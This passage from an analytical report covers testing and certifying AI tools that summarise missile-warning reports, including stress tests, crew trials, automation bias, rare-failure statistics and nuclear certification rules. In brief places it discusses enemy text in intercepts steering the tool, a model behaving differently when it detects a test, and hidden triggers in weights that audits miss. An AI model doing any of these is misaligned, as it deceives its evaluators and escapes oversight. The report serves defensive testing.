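The headquarters could still accept the delivered version for a narrower use, summarising reports from sensors and imagery analysts while the officer reads the intercepted messages herself. The specification would have to exclude intercepts, and the software would have to block them, since officers might forget a written instruction to leave them out on a busy night. The red team would then look for other ways an enemy's words could reach the tool, such as an imagery analyst's report that quotes an intercept. If the team found one, or if officers in a crew trial couldn't read the intercepts in time, the headquarters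 should refuse the tool.

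## Stress tests and trials with human crews

A warning-summary tool can also fail without enemy interference, because a real crisis may differ from the data that engineers used to build and test the tool. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. For example, if the radars worked in every training case, a crisis in which two radars fall silent is a shift, as is a new type of missile or an unusually large number of reports. Stress tests deliberately create such conditions.

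The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, requires testers to keep an independent set of cases that developers never see. The set must allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data. The manual as issued excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it would not cover a summary tool built on a language model. The headquarters can still follow it voluntarily, alongside CDAO's four test levels. Stress tests can cover the model inside a larger system, and crew trials add its users and a realistic mission.

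### Finding the point of collapse

Testers begin by worsening one condition and keeping the others normal, so that if errors rise, they know which condition is responsible. They might raise the number of reports an hour, switch off one radar and then two, make two sensors give contradictory readings, or cut a satellite link for ten minutes. They might also write cases in which the other side uses tactics that appear in no exercise. For a drone, they would also change the terrain.

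The specification covers up to 60 reports an hour, but a crisis may bring more, so testers should also test higher rates. In this invented example, two bidders' tools each summarise 400 cases at each rate, and every case contains a contradicting report.

| Reports an hour | Tool A: omissions | Tool A: omissions with a warning | Tool B: omissions | Tool B: omissions with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
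| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 86 | 3 | 0 |
| 120 | 210 | 205 | 120 | 6 |

Tool A's performance collapses between 80 and 100 reports an hour, and Tool B's between 100 and 120. Testers can narrow these ranges by trying rates in between. Four hundred cases are enough to reveal a collapse, but too few to show that a tool meets a limit of 1 omission in 1,000.

Tool B can handle more reports, but Tool A may be the safer purchase. At 120 reports an hour, Tool B makes 114 omissions without a warning, compared with 5 for Tool A, so an officer using Tool A would usually know to go back to the original reports. Testers also need to count warnings on good summaries, because a tool that put a warning on every summary would show no unwarned omissions in this table.

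DoD's manual says testers should check whether users can still predict and interpret a system's actions once it leaves its expected range. It also says fielded systems should be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the watch floor, a safer mode could be a plain list of reports sorted by time and source.

Some failures appear only when two conditions coincide. A tool might handle a silent radar or a flood of reports, but not both at once. Four conditions with three levels each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen combinations include every pairing of levels for any two conditions. This is the idea behind what the manual calls combinatorial testing. These nine can still miss a failure that requires three conditions together, so testers should add the combinations they most expect in a war, such as an attack that cuts links, silences radars and floods the watch floor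 with reports.

### Replaying three false alarms

Without data from a real attack, testers can still reconstruct some famous false alarms.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, mistakenly reported a Soviet attack, and air-defence aircraft took off. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites a US diplomatic account in which built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* gives the time as three minutes.

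In a replay, the tool would receive complete and convincing data about an attack from one source, while the other sensors detected nothing. To pass, it would have to report that no other sensor had detected the attack, however well the details fitted together.

The episode is also a warning about how militaries accept new systems. The Air Force had accepted NORAD's new computer system two months earlier, although GAO had warned of serious problems with it. Those problems did not necessarily cause the alarm. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault. One remedy was a test facility separate from the operational headquarters, so that tests would no longer affect the live system.

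The 1980 alarms came from faulty hardware. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, traces them to a minicomputer at NORAD that prepared warning data for other command centres. It should have sent a string of zeros when there was nothing to report, but it began inserting random 2s. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, jumped to 200 missiles and later showed 2,020. The display at the Pentagon's command centre showed none for 12 minutes, then 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. Strategic Air Command ordered crews to start their engines, and Pacific Command launched its airborne command post.

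Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start, because the same boards showed no detections from radars or satellites. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. The alert still lasted about half an hour.

To pass this replay, a tool would have to report that the command centres disagreed and that no sensor supported any of their counts. It could do so only if it received the sensor data as well as the counts. If the headquarters planned to supply only the counts, the replay would reveal a flaw in the system's design that a better model could not fix.

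After the false warning on 3 June, technicians installed a check to catch the fault, but a similar error got past it three days later and crews started their engines again. Testers should therefore replay variations of an incident after each repair. *Defensive Watch* attributes the errors to a faulty 46-cent chip, though GAO (1985) also blamed lax test procedures for the false warnings of those years.

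On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly detected one US missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

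This is the hardest of the three replays. Satellites can detect a launch minutes before the missile comes within a radar's view, so a lack of radar detections at first neither confirms nor contradicts the warning. A good summary would make clear that one satellite system had reported five launches, that nothing had confirmed them, and when radars should be able to detect the missiles. It should not dismiss the warning just because five missiles seem too few. Petrov reasoned this way and was right that night, but another attacker might start with a small strike.

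Each replay also needs a second version in which the attack is real and the sensors gradually confirm it, so that a tool cannot pass by dismissing every warning. The 1980 memo raised the concern that people, too, might ignore a real warning after repeated false alarms. Testers should also change the dates, numbers and place names, because accounts of these incidents are almost certainly in language models' training data.

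### Exercise data that loses its label

AI could repeat the 1979 mistake less visibly. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second puts the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way, so an officer sees three documents that agree but all come from one invented event. The article mentions a US Army planning experiment and NATO's Steadfast Duel exercise, both reported in October 2026, but says neither announcement reported such a breach.

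The article proposes an explicit acceptance test of whether a system keeps exercises separate from real operations. Testers would remove the label from a fictional report, insert contradictory reports, replay an old briefing and send a simulated order towards a protected live system. They would record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether later tasks continued after the first program stopped, and how quickly people regained control. The article also recommends that training accounts expire and, by default, cannot authorise real operations.

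On the watch floor, testers could feed 200 exercise reports into an isolated copy of the system, with the exercise labels removed from half of them. The system should fail the test if any summary presents an unlabeled report as verified. A language model cannot reliably restore a missing label, because a well-written exercise report reads like a real one. Other software would have to check each report's origin before the model received it, and hold back or mark any it could not confirm. The test should also include three reports copied from one original, which the summary should treat as a single piece of evidence.

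NATO's AI strategy calls for traceability but does not prescribe this test. Eurasia Review answers the possible objection that such controls would make exercises slow and artificial by proposing to keep the scenario as difficult as before and limit only what its outputs can authorise outside the exercise. That seems right, although the limit is hard to enforce in live exercises, which use real aircraft and communications.

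### How to run a crew trial

A system that does well in simulation may not do well with real users. DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in a simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of CNAS said that pilots ended the test in response to many of the new behaviours that had excited people in simulation. He advises involving operators long before the operational test.

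A crew trial for the summary tool should compare officers alone, the tool alone and officers with the tool, all on the same cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that shows why each comparison matters. Physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Someone who tested only the model would have expected a large improvement that the physicians did not achieve.

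*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found no evidence that people working with a language model were more accurate than the model alone. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases or structured tasks. Watch officers receive reports continuously, so their trial should run in real time, on a night shift, with the usual interruptions.

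DoD's manual suggests measuring accuracy, response time, workload and whether users notice unexpected behaviour. For the watch floor, testers should plant errors in some summaries and record how many the officers catch, how long they take and how often they open the original reports. They should also count correct summaries that officers reject. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

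Such a trial needs more officers than most headquarters have. Suppose officers working alone miss 10% of contradictions, and the headquarters wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with the tool. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 decisions

That formula assumes independent decisions. If each officer makes ten, those ten may not be independent, because a careless officer may be careless in all of them. With a correlation of 0.2 between one officer's decisions, the number of decisions required grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group then needs about 550 decisions, or 55 officers. The headquarters could reduce the number of officers needed by having each one work both with and without the tool, on different cases and in random order. It could also share the trial with other headquarters.

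Organisers should recruit more people than the calculated sample size. For an experiment on GPT-5 as an adviser, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used pilot data to set a target of 50 decision-makers in each of four groups. Some participants had to act as human advisers, and 401 people completed the study, which produced 263 usable trials.

Planted errors should also be rare, or officers will check far more carefully than they would in service. If one summary in 50 contains an error, each officer has to read 500 summaries to see ten errors. At five minutes per summary, that takes nearly 42 hours.

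### How often people accept wrong advice

A main purpose of crew trials is to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In the largest military-themed experiment discussed here, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether participants were told it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they were told that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

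Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make crews more suggestible. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures do not measure automation bias directly.

Kahn and colleagues came closer in 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey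 group, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that training caused the difference. Cadets may differ from the public in other ways, and the surveys took place three years apart. The task lasted seconds, so it could not show how people behave after months of accurate summaries. It also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked something the machine failed to mention, which is the larger problem on a watch floor.

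Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. That is reasonable if the description is true, but it also means that an inflated claim about testing could mislead a well-trained crew more than an ignorant one.

Professionals can do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A tool that met the watch floor's specification would be wrong far less often, but its errors would not necessarily be easier to catch. Kahn and colleagues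 cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examining tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work than when online workers judged unfamiliar ones. These differences are a good reason to test watch officers on their own task instead of relying on a rate measured in medicine.

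The tool's design can also affect whether people correct its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Testers could therefore compare a version of the tool in which one click opens the original report with one that requires a search. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that adding explanations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

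Language models may make automation bias worse, because their prose sounds confident even when the content is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a language model, but the trial did not compare the model with simpler software, so it does not show whether language models make the bias worse.

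### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because the units' established practice was to default to automated settings.

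The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had also failed to reach the battery, and the battery's crew lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and had covered too little on spotting false alarms.

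Testing before the war had not led the Army to fix this combination of faults. A test that fires missiles at a Patriot battery can show whether the battery hits them, but not whether the crew would hold fire when the system labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. To find that out, testers would have to fill the crew's screens mostly with friendly aircraft, block some identification signals, cut the link to headquarters and give the crew less than a minute to decide.

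## What testing can show about rare failures

Stress tests and crew trials use hundreds of cases, or a few thousand at most, which is enough to find common errors. The specification for the warning-summary tool sets limits on rare errors, allowing at most 1 omission in 1,000 cases and 1 false "attack" summary in 10,000. If the tool makes neither error in a test, the headquarters still has to work out how rare the result shows each error to be.

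### The rule of three

Suppose the tool fails with probability p on each case, and a failure on one case makes failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one at which:

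(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the headquarters can say with 95% confidence that the tool fails in at most 1 case in 1,000. The last column of this table shows how long the watch floor would take to collect enough real cases if it handles 20 a day and 1 in 50 has a contradicting report.

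| Limit | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 omission in 1,000 cases with a contradicting report | 3,000 | About 20 years |
| 1 false "attack" summary in 10,000 cases without an attack | 30,000 | About 4 years |
| 1 false "attack" summary in a million such cases | 3 million | About 410 years |

The omission limit is the loosest of the three, but it takes longer to test than the second limit because so few real cases contain a contradiction. Testers can write cases instead of waiting for real ones, but officers still have to mark the results. If three officers each marked all 30,000 cases at five minutes a case, they would spend 7,500 hours in total.

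The supplier also needs a tool that fails much less often than the limit allows. A tool that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-case test, and even one that fails once in 10,000 has about a 74% chance. To allow one failure, the headquarters needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

A recent experiment shows how little a short test rules out. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 69 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Forty-eight versions passed all 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran each of these on a million random cases. Twenty-seven never failed, but one failed 10,469 times, or about once in 100 cases. That rate is within the limit given by the rule of three, under which 200 tests without a failure show, with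 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%.

### Why a clean test may show less

The rule of three works only if the test cases are a fair sample of those the tool will meet in use. Suppose 1 real case in 100 is unlike anything in the test, perhaps because it involves a new missile, and the tool wrongly reports an attack in a tenth of these. Its overall rate of false "attack" summaries is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, even if it passed 30,000 test cases without an error. Unfamiliar cases are also likely to arrive together, in a crisis. A model might also behave differently because it detects a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

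The cases must also be independent. If testers write 30,000 cases as 150 variations on each of 200 originals, a tool that handles one variation correctly will probably handle most of the others. With a correlation of 0.1 between variations, the adjustment used for the crew trial divides the number of cases by 1 + 149 × 0.1, or 15.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 1,900 independent cases, which support a limit of roughly 1 in 630.

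The tool must also stay the same. If it fails on case 20,000 and the supplier changes the model, the earlier clean results came from a different tool. Testers can rerun the old cases, but they also need new ones, because the supplier may have used the failed case to tune the model. The same applies to every later update.

Finally, the markers must notice every failure. If they miss half of them, a clean test supports a limit of only about 6/n.

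### Why most "attack" summaries would be wrong

In the benchmark example, less than 1% of the "attack" summaries would have been correct in service, but that tool broke the limit on false alarms. A tool that met the limit would do little better if real attacks were rarer still. Suppose 1 case in a million is a real attack, the tool detects 99.9% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 other cases. In a million cases it would report the one real attack, almost certainly, and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that an "attack" summary is right is therefore:

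0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 100) ≈ 1%

Better detection would hardly help, since even if the tool detected every attack, only 1% of its "attack" summaries would be right. For half of them to be right, the supplier would have to cut false alarms to 1 in a million, and the headquarters would need 3 million clean cases to confirm that rate. The 99.9% detection rate is also hard to support, because the tool would have to detect 3,000 attacks without a miss, and testers would have to invent all of them.

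A tool whose "attack" summaries are right 1% of the time can still be useful if they only prompt the officer to check the sensors. It is dangerous if she takes "the tool is wrong once in 10,000 cases" to mean that a particular "attack" summary has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

The answer also depends heavily on the political situation. If 1 case in 1,000 were a real attack during a severe crisis, the same tool's "attack" summaries would be right about 91% of the time. Nobody can measure that base rate, so the officer and her commanders have to estimate it from other intelligence. If an AI-written briefing has wrongly persuaded them that the other side is dispersing its missiles, they will set the base rate too high and may believe a false alarm, even though the warning tool is working as specified.

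### Two tools can make the same mistake

The headquarters could buy a second tool and report an attack only when both tools do. If each raises a false alarm in 1 case in 10,000 and they fail independently, both will do so in only 1 case in 100 million. At the original base rate of one attack in a million cases, a joint "attack" report would be right about 99% of the time. But the pair would miss about 2 attacks in 1,000 instead of 1.

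This reasoning fails if the same cause can make both tools fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each tool's false alarms come from inputs that trigger both, such as an ambiguous phrase in an intercepted message. The joint false-alarm rate is then about 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher than if the tools failed independently. When both tools reported an attack, they would be right about 9% of the time instead of 99%.

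Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Buying the two best models on the market may therefore provide less protection than you would expect from their separate scores.

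Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on how often pairs erred together predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. Still, the result is a good reason to measure joint failures directly where possible.

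Having models vote doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Voting did better for computer programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). But groups of three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

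In the interceptor experiment, at least two of the 48 versions failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. Voting removed errors that only one version in a group made, but not errors that two shared.

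None of these studies tested tools that summarise warning reports, so the headquarters can't use the results to estimate what share of its two tools' false alarms would have a common cause, but the results do show that it shouldn't assume the share is zero.

### The limits set out in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why that share is hard to measure when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli (1993) worked at NASA on software for uses such as flight control, and their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also mentions the arming of nuclear warheads. They considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is at most 1 in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

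Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the testing enough, because the faults that remain are the ones that appear least often. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one real program and estimated that the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the reliability target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Suppose a system runs two versions of a program together, and each version fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of 1,000. Testing can therefore show that failures aren't independent, but it can't establish that they are when joint failures are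 this rare.

The first of these arguments applies only partly to the warning-summary tool. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. The watch floor has 20 cases a day. If the tool summarises one case in ten seconds, 100 copies could process 3 million cases in less than four days. It is harder to write 3 million realistic cases and know the right answer to each.

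Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a buyer with no prior opinion should give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For the summary tool, 30,000 clean cases would mean an even chance of at least one false "attack" summary in the next 30,000, or about four years of service. The same clean cases support the 95% limit of 1 in 10,000, which sounds much more reassuring.

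To justify more confidence, the buyer needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini find that the usual kinds add little. If a supplier's method has produced n successful systems out of n, a buyer with no other information should give the next one a probability of success of:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short. Combining a good record with a test that finds no failures helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the most critical systems would need.

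Both papers concern conventional software, but their statistics apply equally to a language model because they depend on how often a system fails, not how it works. Later writers have sometimes cited the second paper for a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they set one. They say that how reliable a buyer can show a system to be depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence the buyer wants.

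### Four ways to get further

Simulation is the most direct response, and according to the 2011 article, faster computers have made very long tests practical. A program could simulate an event, such as a satellite launch that resembles an attack, and generate the reports each sensor would send. Because the event is simulated, testers would know whether it was an attack. But the program can generate only the kinds of event its programmers thought of, so 3 million cases without a failure would support a failure-rate limit of 1 in a million only for those kinds.

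In practice, another language model would also have to mark the 3 million summaries. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. Officers would have to check the judge on a sample that included summaries that falsely report an attack. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that once a test is long enough, doubts remain about the test equipment and the answer key.

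In formal verification, engineers describe software mathematically and prove that it has a certain property for every possible input, so they don't have to rely on a sample. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, say this is practical only if designers build the system with proof in mind. For the watch floor, engineers might prove that the display lists every incoming report, even if the summary leaves one out, or that the tool cannot send messages outside the room. They could not prove that a summary never implies an attack, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a sentence implies. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a description of the system, which may differ from the system itself.

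Conservative Bayesian methods combine test results with prior belief, but ask the assessor for only as much belief as she can defend. Suppose she gives a small piece of software a probability θ of having no faults at all, and won't guess how often it fails if it has some. After n clean trials, the chance that it fails on the next one is:

(1 − θ) × p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

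The method uses whichever value of p makes this chance highest. If θ is 90%, then after 3,000 clean trials the chance is at most about 1 in 76,000. If θ is 50%, it is at most about 1 in 11,000. Either result would be a large gain from a short test. However, no one could seriously claim that a language model might be free of faults, so θ would be zero and the method would give no useful limit. The method suits the small, simple parts around the model, especially those that engineers have already tried to verify.

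The fourth approach is to restrict what the tool may do, so that nobody has to show its failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear-power guideline under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

The watch floor could similarly use simple software, connected directly to the sensors, to check each "attack" summary. If no sensor had detected a launch, the software would withhold the summary and show the officer the original reports. If the tool produces a false "attack" summary in 1 case in 10,000 and the check lets through 1 in 100 of those, a false summary reaches the officer in 1 case in a million. Testers could support these two figures with 30,000 clean cases for the tool and 300 false summaries for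 the check, instead of 3 million cases. They also wouldn't have to assume that the two fail independently, because they would measure the check on false summaries. But those summaries would have to resemble the ones the tool produces.

This seems the most promising of the four for a language model, but the check would not catch omissions or a false track from a faulty radar, and it would withhold a correct summary if the sensor links had failed. It also protects only the officer who sees the summary on that display. The software would have to block copying and forwarding, because a commander who received the text in a briefing would have neither the check nor the original reports.

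## Nuclear certification rules and machine-learned models

Before the U.S. Air Force uses equipment or software with nuclear weapons, it must formally find that the item meets rules on safety, security and control. This is called nuclear certification. The Air Force operates the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles and publishes many of its certification rules, so outsiders can assess whether a machine-learned model could meet them.

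The rules serve the DoD's four nuclear surety standards, which the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) reproduces. The standards require positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure.

### What the Air Force certifies

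The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last amended in March 2026, covers the procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and organisations that handle, maintain or operate nuclear weapons. Even hoists need certification, and the chains and straps that hold a weapon in place during shipping have certified status.

When engineers want to add new software to a nuclear-capable bomber, the programme manager describes the change and its likely effects in a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement. Safety officials, nuclear weapons specialists and the command that flies the bomber then decide whether the change needs certification. If it does, they and the manager agree on a plan that sets out the required tests, analyses and documents.

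Design certification has up to four parts: compatibility with the weapon, safety of the design, safety rules for the whole weapon system, and the technical manuals that crews follow. Operational certification covers the unit that will use the software. The unit's members must be trained and pass a reliability screening programme, and the unit must pass an inspection. The Air Force keeps a master list of certified items. Units with a nuclear mission may use only listed items in nuclear operations and must review changes to the list at least once a month.

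The U.S. Air Force's *DAFMAN 91-118* (2020) treats some ordinary commercial equipment as certified as long as nobody modifies it. The Air Force Safety Center must approve modifications that could affect the equipment's software, so a supplier that sent out monthly updates might need approval every month.

### How independent analysts examine software

The strictest software rules protect what the U.S. Air Force calls critical signals, which ready a weapon for use or make it safe again. These signals include the code that authorises a weapon and the command to launch it. An authorised person must deliberately initiate every signal that readies a weapon. The software must receive two distinct human affirmations before it sends the final, irreversible signal, but the operator must be able to cancel the earlier steps with one action. Designers should avoid any system that would prepare a weapon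 automatically unless someone stopped it.

If software could alter a critical signal, an independent team performs a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The team can't belong to the same company or government organisation as the developers. It writes its own tests and keeps them secret, and its fault reports must not reveal which test found the fault. Members can't join the developers of the same software for at least three years after leaving the team. The analysts read the source code, looking for sabotage as well as mistakes. Finally, they rebuild the program from that code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered.

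Less critical software, such as a component that carries targeting data inside a bomber, goes through a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation. An independent team also does this evaluation, but the team mainly checks that the software does what it should and doesn't search for sabotage.

The Air Force also restricts how developers write the software. They normally have to use the programming languages Ada, C or C++, and the program must not be able to change its own instructions. General-purpose computers may not affect critical signals. Developers can use commercial or open-source code only after a full review of its source, with an exception for some operating systems. When they buy the tools that turn source code into a running program, they should hide the program's purpose from the vendor, so that nobody can tamper with a copy of the tools meant for nuclear weapons work.

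Change control is just as strict, and the Air Force may field only the exact configuration it certified. If engineers move a critical program to a different processor or rebuild it with different tools, analysts should examine it again even if the code is unchanged. Updates to neighbouring software may require new tests of how it interacts with the critical program, and several small updates can together trigger a new review. The Air Force bans continuous delivery for critical software because frequent releases that rely on the developer's own tests would bypass the independent team.

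### Which demands a model could meet

The manual, as amended in 2022, has no rules written for machine learning, but its definition of software appears to cover a model's weights. The definition includes external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect how a weapon system operates. Without it, a supplier might argue that the weights are only data and that analysts need to examine just the short program that runs them.

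| Demand | Could a machine-learned model meet it? | What the buyer would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An independent team tests the software in secret | Yes | Test cases that the supplier has never seen |
| The software cannot modify itself | Yes, if the buyer freezes the weights | Protected storage and a check each time the model loads |
| The fielded copy matches the certified one | Yes, if the model runs on the buyer's machines | A bit-for-bit comparison |
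| Analysts examine every significant change | Yes for a frozen model, no for one that the supplier updates at will | Control over updates, and time to repeat the analysis |
| Analysts can understand the software by reading it | No | No equivalent exists for a large model |
| No general-purpose computer affects critical signals | Possibly for a small model, hardly for a large language model | Dedicated hardware |
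| Analysts can rebuild the software from its source | Only with a new form of evidence | Secure records of the data and training, since retraining rarely gives identical weights |
| The software does nothing unintended | Only with a new form of evidence | Searches for hidden behaviour, or a mathematical proof |

A small network that sorts radar tracks would have a much better chance of certification than a frontier language model. Engineers could write the code that runs it in C++, put it on a dedicated chip and never change its weights. But analysts still couldn't tell from the weights why it classifies one object as a missile and another as a satellite.

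The requirement to search for unintended behaviour is the hardest to replace for machine-learned models. In ordinary code, analysts can look for lines that never run during a test, which might hide a fault or sabotage. They cannot do this with a model, because the same weights that produce a normal summary may also store a hidden trigger. The audit methods described earlier are a partial substitute, but on the hardest AuditBench models they found the planted behaviour in less than a quarter of investigations. An audit that found nothing would therefore be a poor basis for certifying that a model has no such behaviour.

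Mathematical proof could give a certifying official stronger evidence than any number of sample radar tracks. A paper on AI in NC3, republished by the Republic of Agora (2025), argues that it is becoming possible, for certain classes of problem, to prove that an AI system will never falter under standard operating conditions. With a small network, for instance, engineers might prove that it will never label an object below a stated speed a "missile", whatever the other readings. The proof would not show whether the radar had measured the speed correctly. The paper also calls for a better understanding of when such techniques apply and what their limits are.

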